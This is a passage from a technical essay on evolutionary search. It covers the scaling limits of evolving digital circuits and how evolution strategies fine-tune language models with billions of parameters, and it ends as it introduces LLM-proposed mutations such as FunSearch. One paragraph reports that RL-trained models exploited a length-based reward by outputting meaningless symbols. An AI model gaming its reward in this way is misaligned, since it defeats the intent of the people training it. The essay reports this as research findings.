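The last obstacle is the size of the specification. In *How to Evolve Complex Combinational Circuits From Scratch?* (2014), Vasicek and Sekanina pointed out that researchers had overlooked this problem. The truth table of a 32-bit multiplier has 2^64 rows of 64 bits each and would fill about 150 million terabytes, so even a perfect search algorithm could not use it.

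### From four bits to five

The 4-bit multiplier was the best-known large result of the early years. Vassilev, Job and Miller published one in 2000. *Generalized Disjunction Decomposition for Evolvable Hardware* (Stomeo, Kalganova and Lambert, 2006) reports that the search took 643 million generations. According to Sekanina, the team's best version, with 57 gates, started from a conventional 64-gate design rather than random circuits.

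By 2014, evolving a 4-bit multiplier from a random start had become routine. Hrbacek and Sekanina (2014), in *Towards Highly Optimized Cartesian Genetic Programming*, translated each candidate into machine code and spread the search over a computer cluster. Their only 5-bit run found a correct multiplier after four and a half hours on 120 processor cores.

Vasicek uses this step to separate the cost of an evaluation from the number of evaluations. The truth table grows from 256 rows to 1,024, so each evaluation takes about 4 times as long. The number of gates roughly doubles. But the search, by Vasicek's account, needs more than 170 times as many evaluations, so the total work increases by a factor of about:

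4 × 170 = 680

Hrbacek and Sekanina's timings suggest that this may be too high. With 60 cores, the 4-bit search took 191 seconds on average, or 3.2 core-hours, and the 5-bit search took 548 core-hours, 172 times as much. Vasicek's factor of 170 may therefore already be the increase in total work, in which case multiplying it by 4 counts the slower evaluations twice. But the 4-bit search was more efficient with fewer cores. With six, it needed only 0.9 core-hours, and the 5-bit run took about 600 times that. The exact factor is uncertain because there was only one 5-bit run. On any of these figures, the longer truth table accounts for only a small part of the increase.

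Going from 6 cores to 60 made the 4-bit search only 2.8 times as fast. Other researchers built accelerators from graphics processors and FPGAs, but Vasicek concludes that none of this substantially improved the scaling of gate-level evolution. If each further bit multiplied the work by 170, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only one more bit in the same time.

### Splitting the circuit

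An engineer would divide a large circuit into smaller ones. Kalganova's group at Brunel University automated this. Their program first tries to evolve the whole circuit. When the score stops improving, the program splits the circuit into simpler ones, evolves them separately and joins the results. Stomeo and colleagues added a way to reduce the number of inputs.

The parity of 17 inputs can be computed by setting one input aside. If that input is 0, the answer is the parity of the other 16, and if it is 1, the answer is the opposite. Evolution can therefore search for a circuit with 16 inputs and two outputs, one for each case. A fixed switch, called a multiplexer, then uses the input that was set aside to choose between the outputs. Setting aside two inputs leaves a circuit with 15 inputs and four outputs, and so on. Each input set aside halves the number of rows in the truth table, although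 the total number of output bits stays the same. The program simulates the circuit once per row, so fewer rows mean fewer simulations. One generation took 36 seconds when the evolved circuit had all 17 inputs and 16 milliseconds when it had only two.

With this method the group evolved a 17-input parity circuit, a 6-bit multiplier, and alu4, a benchmark circuit with 14 inputs. For the multiplier, they set aside three of the twelve inputs, which left a circuit with nine inputs and 96 outputs to evolve. Three runs took an average of 2.5 million generations and 32 hours. *On Evolution of Relatively Large Combinational Logic Circuits*, an earlier paper by Stomeo, Kalganova and colleagues, reports averages for smaller multipliers of 9,156 generations for three bits, 87,411 for four and 506,347 for five. Each added bit still multiplied the number of generations by between five and ten. The group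 estimated that the method could reach 21 inputs.

The multiplexers are not evolved, and they can become very large. By the group's formula, a multiplexer with *c* control inputs needs 4(2^*c* − 1) gates. If evolution handles only two of the 17 parity inputs, the other 15 control a multiplexer of 131,068 gates, although a chain of 16 XOR gates could compute the same function. At that extreme, the method builds the truth table in hardware. With only a few control inputs, the multiplexer is small, but evolution still has to solve nearly the whole problem.

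### Larger parts and shorter genotypes

Evolution can also combine larger parts, such as adders or comparators, instead of single gates. According to Stomeo and colleagues, this approach produced a 3-bit multiplier in 30 generations, while a gate-level search for a compact one had taken three million.

Sekanina used it to design a filter that removes specks from pictures. The search could choose and connect up to 32 components, each working on whole 8-bit numbers. The score was the average error per pixel on a training picture. In a test picture with black or white specks on 5 per cent of its pixels, the evolved filter reduced the noise to 37.5 decibels below the signal, compared with 27.9 for a standard filter. It also took up about a quarter less chip area. Vasicek cites a later filter with 25 inputs that would need more than 1,500 gates if built from single gates.

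These designs are useful, but evolution did less than you would think from the number of gates. The search arranged far fewer components than gates, and people had chosen those components to suit the task. A filter also doesn't have to restore every pixel exactly.

Another remedy is an indirect encoding, in which the genotype holds rules for growing a circuit instead of a list of its gates. Stomeo and colleagues credit Gordon with evolving a 12-input parity circuit this way. Parity suits this method because its circuit repeats one small piece, so a short rule can describe it. An irregular circuit may have no such short description.

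Many researchers thought that evolution could not produce large circuits without an indirect encoding. Sekanina's own work includes a partial counterexample, a set of test circuits with up to about a million gates, evolved to have a chosen level of testability (how easily an engineer can detect faults in them). Evolution set only the connections between ready-made components, and the circuits did not have to compute any particular function. Still, they show that a large circuit need not be hard to evolve if the requirement is easy to check and many different circuits meet it.

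### Improving circuits that already work

In 2011 Vasicek and Sekanina avoided the truth table by starting with a correct circuit and using CGP only to reduce the number of gates. The program then has to check whether a mutated child does exactly the same thing as its parent, and chip designers already had good software for checking this.

The check connects both circuits to the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. If there is none, the circuits are equivalent, and the child's score is its number of gates. Otherwise the evolutionary algorithm rejects the child. The search can take extremely long in the worst case, but a mutation usually affects only a small part of the circuit,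 and only that part needs to be checked.

In 2015 Vasicek combined this check with ordinary simulation, which quickly exposes many of the faulty children, and tried it on a hundred real-world circuits. The largest, an audio-chip controller, had 16,158 gates and 2,176 inputs, so its truth table would have about 10^655 rows. Fifteen minutes of evolution per circuit reduced the number of gates by an average of 34 per cent.

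Critics objected that the method needs a working circuit to start from. Vasicek replies that conventional design software also starts from a working description, which the designer supplies and the software improves. This is a good defence of the method as an engineering tool. But the result provides little evidence about whether evolution could have found the controller, because people had already worked out what the circuit should do and one way to do it, and the search moved only between working circuits.

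Even so, Vasicek found that the program was inefficient. It generated about 180 candidates for every one that still worked and was no larger than its parent, so about 99.5 per cent of the running time went on circuits that it discarded. A single child per generation gave the best results, which Vasicek takes as another sign that the mutations were poor. Neutral mutations gave no advantage, although they had been important in evolving the AND programs.

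### Starting from random circuits

An equivalence check can't guide a search that starts from random circuits, because it would reject almost all of them without indicating which was closest to correct, as in the Needle problem. Vasicek and Sekanina therefore used binary decision diagrams to count a circuit's errors quickly.

A binary decision diagram is like a flow chart that tests one input at a time and ends in 0 or 1. It merges identical parts, so it can be far smaller than a truth table. The diagram for frg1, a benchmark circuit with 28 inputs, has 91 nodes, while its truth table has 268 million rows. To score a candidate, the program builds a diagram that gives 1 wherever the candidate's output differs from the specification, then counts those cases without listing them. For frg1, this reduced the time to score a generation from an estimated 30 seconds to less than half a millisecond.

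Each of sixteen benchmark circuits had a hundred three-hour runs from random starts. Twelve evolved correctly at least once. The table shows some of the successes and all four failures. The conventional gate counts come from ABC, an academic design program.

| Circuit | Inputs | Gates, conventional | Successful runs | Gates, best evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tcon | 17 | 33 | 100% | 25 |
| alu4 | 14 | 1,059 | 58% | 70 |
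| frg1 | 28 | 103 | 54% | 44 |
| ex5 | 8 | 505 | 7% | 155 |
| cordic | 23 | 63 | 0% | – |
| apex4 | 9 | 2,868 | 0% | – |
| table5 | 17 | 1,500 | 0% | – |
| C499 | 41 | 185 | 0% | – |

The successful circuits were on average about half the size of the conventional versions, so one advantage of a random start is that it doesn't tie the search to a human design. But the largest successes are about a hundredth of the size of the audio controller. The circuit with the most gates, about 155, has only eight inputs, and the one with the most inputs, 28, has only 44 gates. The 155-gate result doesn't depend on the new scoring method, because evolution scored with ordinary truth tables solved the same circuit in 13 per cent of runs, with 152 gates.

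Faster scoring did help with some of the others. The program ran about nine times as many generations on alu4 in three hours, and its success rate rose from zero to 58 per cent. But 230 million generations per run were not enough for cordic. Cordic has fewer inputs than frg1 and needs fewer gates than frg1's conventional version, and scoring a candidate takes about the same time. Vasicek concludes that neither genotype length nor evaluation time can explain the failure. The shape of the fitness landscape is the obvious possible cause, but nobody had established what makes cordic hard.

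The best cordic circuits got 99.4 per cent of the output bits right, but they used only about 12 gates on average, so they were probably crude approximations rather than nearly finished designs. The percentage of correct bits is therefore a poor measure of how much of the search remains.

Decision diagrams also don't help with multipliers, because the diagram of a multiplier itself grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

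### Better-informed mutations

Vasicek blamed much of the inefficiency on blind mutation and suggested using knowledge about circuits to choose mutations. Hodan, Mrazek and Vasicek (2020) tried one way of doing this in *Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design*.

Their program picks a gate and one of its two inputs. For each row of the truth table, it works out what the circuit would output if that input were 0 and if it were 1. This gives a list of the values the input should have, with blanks where both values would do equally well. The program compares this list with the signals from all the gates it could connect there, including unused gates it has just rewired at random, and connects the best match. A blind mutation would choose among these connections at random.

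They ran each search 15 times from a starting circuit with no active gates. These are the averages for the successful runs.

| Circuit | Inputs | Evaluations | Time | Gates, evolved | Gates, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit adder | 8 | 2,376 | 0.4 seconds | 41 | 17 |
| 10-bit adder | 20 | 23,544 | 22 minutes | 102 | 47 |
| 3-bit multiplier | 6 | 5,977 | 1.3 seconds | 197 | 33 |
| 4-bit multiplier | 8 | 85,253 | 39 seconds | 1,049 | 67 |
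| 5-bit multiplier | 10 | 712,077 | 43 minutes | 4,476 | 113 |

The 5-bit multiplier took an average of 43 minutes on one processor core, excluding eleven runs that failed, compared with 548 core-hours in 2014. The improvement shows that part of the earlier computing time was due to the way CGP chose its mutations, not to the multiplier itself.

Effort still rises steeply with circuit size, but for different reasons in adders and multipliers. From the 4-bit adder to the 10-bit adder, the number of evaluations rises only tenfold, but the time rises about 3,000-fold because the truth table grows so long. Adding one bit to the multiplier raises the number of evaluations about eightfold and the time 66-fold. The multipliers also become more wasteful as they grow. The 5-bit multiplier has about 40 times as many gates as a conventional design, so there is much more to simulate in each evaluation.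 Evolution is good at removing surplus gates, but that would be a separate task.

### Parity with thirty inputs

A 30-input parity circuit needs only 29 XOR gates in a chain. Vasicek reports that CGP never found it, even with XOR gates available.

As with the XOR programs described earlier, a circuit that ignores even one input is wrong on exactly half of the rows. Any circuit with a different score must therefore depend on all 30 inputs, which takes at least 29 two-input gates, as many as the complete solution has. Smaller circuits all get the same score, so selection has no improvement to act on until a circuit reaches that size. In Vasicek's runs, the circuits stayed at a few gates.

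The exponential-time proof by Dang and colleagues doesn't cover these runs, because Vasicek allowed other gates. Those gates made partial success possible in principle but didn't help in practice. For example, a circuit that is wrong for only one combination of inputs could consist of a complete parity circuit plus extra gates that reverse its answer for that combination, which is harder to find than the parity circuit alone.

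Evolution can design smaller parity circuits. Hodan and colleagues' informed mutations found the 10-input circuit, whose truth table has only 1,024 rows, in about 600 evaluations with XOR gates and 12,000 without them. Each informed mutation compares the signals of many gates, so it takes far more computation than an uninformed one.

Vasicek suggests adding a second measure to the score, such as the number of inputs that the circuit uses. For parity, this would provide the missing steps. It gives away less than spelling out the chain of gates, since a truth table already shows which inputs matter. Removing the XOR gates would also change the landscape, but Vasicek attributes much of evolution's advantage over conventional design software to its effective use of XOR. It was still an open question whether many other useful functions have landscapes like parity's.

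### Circuits that may be slightly wrong

Some applications don't need exact arithmetic. A neural network that recognises pictures usually works almost as well if its multipliers make small errors, and simpler multipliers save power and chip area. Conventional design software is built to produce exact circuits, so it offers no established best design for an approximate one.

Evolution suits this task well. The search starts with a correct multiplier and removes or changes gates, keeping the error below a limit. Many mutations that would make an exact multiplier useless are therefore improvements. The task also has many acceptable solutions, with different compromises between size and accuracy, whereas an exact specification rejects any circuit with even one wrong bit.

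*A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (2023) describes a library of 471 approximate 8-bit multipliers evolved from conventional ones. In *Evolutionary design of complex approximate combinational circuits*, Vasicek and Sekanina used decision diagrams to measure errors and produced approximate versions of 16 circuits with 27 to 50 inputs.

In May 2026, Galeta and Sekanina reported in *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* 8-bit multipliers that were smaller than the best in an existing library at four of the five error limits they tried, all except the strictest, 1 per cent. They used mutations that a neural network had learned from thousands of earlier designs. Every search started from one of six exact multipliers. Each candidate's score was its chip area, provided that its largest error stayed within the limit and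 that multiplying by zero always gave zero. The program checked a candidate's size first, then the multiplications by zero, and only then the rest of the truth table, so it could reject most bad candidates with little computation.

Galeta and Sekanina also cite earlier work on approximate 32-bit multipliers, which have 64 inputs. These are much larger than the 5-bit multipliers evolved from random starts, but the task is very different, because evolution simplifies a circuit that already multiplies instead of having to find one from scratch.

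### Analogue circuits

John Koza had more success with analogue circuits, in which voltages vary continuously. Vasicek writes that Koza's 2010 survey reports tens of automatically produced designs that could compete with human ones, and that evolving them took far fewer evaluations than evolving digital circuits does.

The likely reason is a smoother fitness landscape. A slightly larger resistor usually changes an amplifier's output slightly, and the score can reflect the difference, whereas replacing an AND gate with an XOR gate may change much of a truth table. Thompson's tone discriminator benefited from the same effect once he scored its average output voltage. Analogue designers also usually accept a response close enough to the target, as users of approximate multipliers do. Koza's circuits are therefore good evidence that evolution can invent designs, but they don't show that it could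 invent large digital ones.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Hodan and colleagues still described the 5-bit multiplier as the most complex multiplier evolved from a random start. For circuits in general, they gave the 28-input benchmark from 2014 as the record without decomposition. Several more recent papers have different aims. Galeta and Sekanina improve existing 8-bit designs, and Dang and colleagues test their theory on AND functions.

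Others are trying to improve the search itself. CGP researchers have mostly avoided crossover, because gates at the same position in two genotypes can have different roles, and swapping them tends to break both circuits. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Kocherovsky and Banzhaf, 2025) found that crossover works better if it keeps the three numbers of each node together. In its tests, crossover also beat the standard mutation-only method. The comparison was uneven, though, because every method ran for 6,000 generations, but the crossover methods produced 40 children per generation and the standard method only four. The test problems were ten mathematical formulas, with at most 64 active nodes per program, so the results don't show whether crossover would help with large circuits.

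None of these papers was an attempt to set a size record, and someone may have evolved a larger circuit from a random start since 2020.

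## How can evolution strategies adjust billions of parameters?

Evolving a 5-bit multiplier took about 700,000 evaluations, even with informed mutations. In 2025 a research team used an evolution strategy to adjust all 8 billion parameters of a language model in 15,000 evaluations, and its accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 8 to 61 per cent. Unlike the multiplier, the language model already worked before the search began.

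### The update rule

The algorithm keeps one current list of parameters, θ, which is the parent. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw *N* lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_*N*, with one number per parameter. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Multiply each list by a small number σ and add it to the parent. This gives *N* candidates, θ + σε_*i*.
3. Score the candidates and standardise the scores: *Z_i* = (score of candidate *i* − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.
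4. Move the parent: new θ = θ + (α/*N*) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + *Z*₂ε₂ + … + *Z_N*ε_*N*), where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose there are two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the score is 3*x* + *y*, a formula the algorithm doesn't know. The parent is at (1, 2) and scores 5. With σ = 0.1 and four candidates, one step might look like this.

| Candidate | Noise | Position | Score | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
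| A | (1.2, −0.5) | (1.12, 1.95) | 5.31 | 1.09 |
| B | (−0.4, 0.9) | (0.96, 2.09) | 4.97 | −0.23 |
| C | (0.3, 1.1) | (1.03, 2.11) | 5.20 | 0.66 |
| D | (−1.1, −0.3) | (0.89, 1.97) | 4.64 | −1.52 |

Multiplying each noise list by its *Z* and averaging gives (0.82, 0.11). With α = 0.1, the parent moves to (1.08, 2.01) and its score rises to 5.26. The steepest way up is three units of *x* for each unit of *y*. The estimate has nearly eight, so it is rough but still points uphill. Candidate D scored worst, and a genetic algorithm would usually have discarded it, but here it had the most influence because a very bad result pushes the parent strongly in the opposite direction.

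### Why more parameters should mean more noise

With two parameters, only one direction is at right angles to the slope, so little of the step can be wasted. With *d* parameters there are *d* − 1 such directions, and every candidate's noise has a random component in each. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for a score that rises steadily in one direction. On average, a step moves the parent a distance α uphill, whatever the number of parameters. It also moves the parent sideways by about α√((*d* − 1)/*N*).

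| Parameters | Sideways movement per unit uphill, 30 candidates | Candidates needed to make the two equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 999 |
| 1 million | 183 | 1 million |
| 7 billion | 15,000 | 7 billion |

In the last row, the step is within 0.004 degrees of a right angle to the slope. Averaging more candidates reduces the sideways part, but only by the square root of their number. Researchers therefore expected that larger networks would need rapidly growing populations, which would have made the method unworkable for large networks.

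The early results on neural networks fitted that expectation. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train deep networks that controlled simulated robots and played video games, and it did about as well as reinforcement learning. Also in 2017, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues trained networks of up to about four million parameters with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that evolution strategies had trained networks of no more than a few million parameters, with populations of 10,000 or more. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,440 as the largest population that Salimans used. On either figure, a language model a thousand times as large seemed to need a far larger population.

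### Thirty candidates for eight billion parameters

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of writing, using gradients, which measure how the error would change with each parameter. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and gradient-based changes to the parameters make the better answers more likely.

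Qiu and colleagues replaced this last stage with the evolution strategy above and changed every parameter. They tried several models on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They used 30 candidates per step, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for all the models. Each candidate always output its most likely next word, so any difference between two candidates' answers came from their parameters. They ran the search for 500 steps on 200 puzzles and tested the result on 2,000 other puzzles.

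The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. The third column shows the best of five reinforcement learning set-ups, which used the same total number of sample evaluations.

| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
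| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. An earlier comparison included fewer competing methods, the best of which reached 32.5 per cent on Qwen-2.5-3B. Stronger versions of reinforcement learning then cut the evolution strategy's lead on that model from 28 points to 17, so the lead depends a good deal on how well researchers set up the competing methods.

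The method also worked on other tasks. With a population of 50, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent. It raised Qwen-2.5-3B's score on 4-by-4 Sudoku from about 2 per cent to between 66 and 70 per cent. On standard mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method did about as well as three published models trained by reinforcement learning. For this comparison, Qiu and colleagues chose which versions of their model to report partly by their scores on the same tests, which is common practice but tends to inflate the results.

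One experiment rewarded a model only for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes learned to output a few meaningless symbols, unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. The evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it favours parameter settings where nearby settings also score well, so it gains little from a trick that works only at one exact setting. Thompson had noticed a similar drift towards circuits that most mutations don't harm. But evolutionary search can exploit a bad fitness function too, as the evolved radio shows, and this experiment used only two training questions.

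### A replication, and what the models forgot

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley soon repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the same code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Both groups tested two of the same models on Countdown.

| Model | Group | Evolution strategy | Best reinforcement learning |
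|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu | 37.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi | 53.0 | 56.4 |

On the Llama model, the two groups report similar results for the evolution strategy but very different results for reinforcement learning. On three other sets of mathematics problems, GRPO beat the evolution strategy by 0.3 to 4.1 points in five of six comparisons and was slightly behind in the sixth. So an evolution strategy with 30 candidates does improve models with more than a billion parameters, which was the surprising part of the original result, but the claim that it beats reinforcement learning has much weaker support.

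Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the Qwen model kept its earlier skills by repeatedly giving it HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, while it learned Countdown. With GRPO, its HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. With the evolution strategy, the model had learned nearly all it would learn about Countdown after 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. They traced this loss to how much the evolution strategy changed the parameters. After 500 steps, it had moved them about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. It had changed nearly all of them, while GRPO had left around 95 per cent almost untouched. The study used only one model and one test of earlier skills, but this cause is likely to be general.

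The sideways movement in the formula explains this. Hoy, Wang and Pan, cited by Dailey and colleagues, found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) that the total distance matches that of a random walk to within a few per cent. With Qiu's settings, 500 steps move a 7-billion-parameter model about 170 units at random and at most 0.25 units uphill. The ratio is lower than 15,000 because random movements partly cancel from step to step, while uphill ones add up. Almost all of the change to the model is therefore unrelated to the task, so it is unsurprising that some of it damages other skills. Cognizant, the company whose laboratory produced the original result, announced a remedy in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), a post on its website.

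### A few directions that matter

It is harder to explain why the model still works, and even improves, after so much random movement, but a rough count of information helps. In 500 steps the algorithm receives 15,000 scores. Even at 16 bits each, the scores would hold only 30 kilobytes of information, while 8 billion 16-bit parameters fill 16 gigabytes. The scores therefore can't have specified the parameters one by one, and can only have selected a fairly simple change to a model that already contained nearly everything it needed.

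The leading explanation is that a pretrained model needs changes in only a few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found evidence for this with gradient training. They adjusted a small set of numbers, each of which shifts many parameters at once in a fixed pattern, instead of adjusting every parameter separately. Common pretrained models needed surprisingly few such numbers to learn a new task about as well as with full fine-tuning. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, mention a more extreme case, in which another group taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating 13 parameters.

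Suppose the score depends on only ten directions out of seven billion and is flat in all the others. Every random noise list has some component in those ten, so each candidate gives information about them. The parent still moves 15,000 units sideways for each unit uphill, but nearly all of that movement is along flat directions and doesn't affect the score. Only nine sideways directions matter, and with 30 candidates the parent moves √(9/30), or about half a unit, along them for each unit uphill. The search therefore behaves as if the problem had ten parameters. Moves along the flat directions are like neutral mutations in a circuit, except that they don't have to lead anywhere useful.

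Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether larger models need larger populations, using models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, task and noise level, they made 240 random variants, then calculated how much better than the original the best of *N* variants would be on average. On all three tasks, the curve flattened at around 30 to 40 variants for every model. The flattening itself proves little, because the best of any random sample improves slowly after the first few dozen draws. But if larger models needed larger populations, the curve should have flattened at a higher *N* as the models grew, and a 14-fold increase in parameters did not shift it.

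Liang and colleagues did not directly measure how steep the landscape is in each direction, so the claim that only a few directions matter is still an inference. A second observation supports it. If training continues with fixed settings, the score often rises, peaks and then declines. They explain this with a model in which the score improves quickly along a few steep directions, while random movement slowly builds up along a great many nearly flat ones and lowers the score. The gains are larger at first, but the accumulated losses eventually outweigh them. Reinforcement learning showed a similar rise and fall, so the pattern is not unique to evolution.

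### Progress from thirty failures

Liang and colleagues assumed that the method works because good candidates are common around a pretrained model, so a sample of 30 usually includes a few. Dailey and colleagues showed that good candidates don't have to be common. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, a fair share of the candidates beat the parent at first. Partway through the run, that share fell to zero and stayed near zero, but the parent kept improving. The same happened on Countdown and with a different model.

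In seven billion dimensions, all random noise vectors have almost exactly the same length. With σ = 0.001, every candidate lies about 84 units from the parent, give or take less than a thousandth of a unit. Once the parent is good, moving that far in a random direction nearly always lowers the score, and by about the same amount for every candidate. Standardising the scores subtracts their average, which removes this shared loss and leaves the small differences that rank the directions from most to least harmful.

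The parent then takes a much shorter step than any candidate did. Averaging 30 noise lists cancels most of the random parts, and with Qiu's settings the combined step is about 7.6 units long. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, as it does near the top of a smooth hill, the parent loses only about 1/120 as much as each candidate did, and the small uphill part of the step is enough to outweigh that loss.

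Two further tests by Dailey and colleagues support this account. Smaller noise did produce candidates better than the parent, but the parent improved more slowly. The score is jagged at small distances because a tiny change can make the answer to a particular puzzle right or wrong, and with small noise these chance effects obscure the slope. Moving only in the direction of the best candidate also worked, but less well than combining all 30.

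This process differs from the selection described in earlier sections. The (1+1) EA would have rejected all of these candidates and stayed where it was. The evolution strategy works more like a rough measurement of the slope, so it needs a slope to measure. A language model that already solves some of the puzzles provides one. On the Needle problem, all the scores would be equal, leaving no differences to standardise.

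Dailey's analysis also shows why a larger population stops helping. More candidates only reduce the sideways movement, so once that movement does little harm, adding more doesn't help. In the Sudoku runs this happened at about 30 candidates, but that number is not universal. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that training stalls below a certain population if the score is too coarse, as when each answer is marked right or wrong, because too few candidates differ in a useful way. With a finely graded score, earlier researchers had managed with a single pair of candidates per step. Standardising the scores makes very small populations work less well, because with two candidates the better always gets +1 and the worse −1, so a lucky difference on one puzzle counts as much as a real improvement.

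*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct search over all the parameters ineffective and unstable at this scale. It argues from the same fact, that random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles to any useful one, and proposes searching only a small space built from directions that reduce the model's error. The Countdown results from two separate groups are hard to reconcile with "ineffective", but "unstable" is fairer, given the decline after the peak and the loss of earlier skills.

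### The cost compared with gradients

Where gradients are available, they provide far more information than an evolution strategy does. One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every parameter and takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. An evolution strategy that runs the model 30 times gets only 30 numbers. The difference is especially large in pretraining, because the computer can calculate the exact gradient of the error in predicting each word.

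Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning are more evenly matched when fine-tuning a model on puzzles. A right-or-wrong score has no gradient, so reinforcement learning must also generate many answers and use their scores to estimate how to change the parameters. Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of sample evaluations, and Abdi and colleagues found that both needed a similar number of steps on every task except Countdown.

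Evolution strategies save memory. Gradient training has to store intermediate results from every layer, the gradients themselves, and usually some running averages. An evolution strategy only runs the model. It doesn't have to store the noise, because a random number generator restarted from the same seed produces the same numbers. Qiu and colleagues add the noise to one layer at a time and subtract it after the evaluation, so the extra memory is the size of a single layer. Computers that share the work exchange only seeds and scores, while in gradient training they have to exchange gradients as large as the model.

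With large populations, though, the plain method is slow. Every candidate has its own version of every parameter, so the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory instead of calculating. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by restricting the form of the noise. Most of a network's parameters are stored in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary noise requires 16.8 million random numbers per candidate. Their method, EGGROLL, can use just 8,192, one for each row and one for each column. Each entry in the noise table is then its row's number multiplied by its column's number, which makes the table the simplest kind of low-rank matrix.

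The chip can then do the large multiplication with the parent's matrix for the whole population together and add a correction for each candidate that takes little computation. With billion-parameter models and large populations, this made training about a hundred times as fast, reaching up to 91 per cent of the speed of running the model without training it. The restriction does little harm to the search, because many simple matrices can add up to a complicated matrix. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the resulting step approaches that of the ordinary method as the number of parameters grows.

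### Starting from random weights

The speed-up let them try training a language model from random parameters, which Qiu and colleagues had not tried. They chose a network that calculates only with 8-bit whole numbers, which is awkward for gradient methods because whole numbers can't change by tiny amounts. The training was stable, and the finished model needed an average of 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text. Lower is better, and blind guessing would need 8. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, needed 3.58 when they trained it with gradients.

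The comparison shows that an evolution strategy can learn some of the structure of language without gradients or earlier training. It doesn't show that evolution is the better way to pretrain, because the two networks had different designs and used different kinds of numbers, and the gradient method was a plain one. Both models are also very weak compared with the pretrained models that Qiu and colleagues started from.

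But Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 and found that pretraining needed large ones. These sizes are not directly comparable with Qiu's 30, because each of Qiu's candidates answered many questions, while EGGROLL spreads the same kind of work over many more candidates. Starting from random parameters does not always require a large population, since Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with only 16 candidates per step. Nobody in these studies used an evolution strategy to train a language model from random parameters until it was as capable as the models that Qiu improved with 30 candidates.

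## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

A language model can write the mutations for an evolutionary algorithm. Its weights stay fixed, whereas evolution strategies search over them. Lehman, Jain and colleagues pioneered this approach in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Until then, nearly all genetic programming had changed code at random. Programmers make deliberate changes that fit together, and a model trained on records of those changes from sites such as GitHub can imitate them.

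### One cycle of the search

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is a clear example. A person supplies a scorer and a first program, which can be trivial. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that follow.

1. A store holds the programs that have run correctly, with their scores. It keeps them in separate groups, called islands.
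2. The system picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It puts both into a prompt, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the opening line of an empty version 2.
4. The language model continues the text and so writes version 2.
5. An ordinary processor runs the new program and scores it. Programs that crash, take too long or give invalid answers go no further. The rest join the island their parents came from.

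Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Keeping the islands separate limits the kind of takeover that slowed the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road, because a successful family of programs can fill its own island but not the whole store at once.

Apart from step 4, this is an ordinary genetic algorithm with several populations. The language model replaces both mutation and crossover, since it is given two parents and can combine them.

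### How many proposals are useful?

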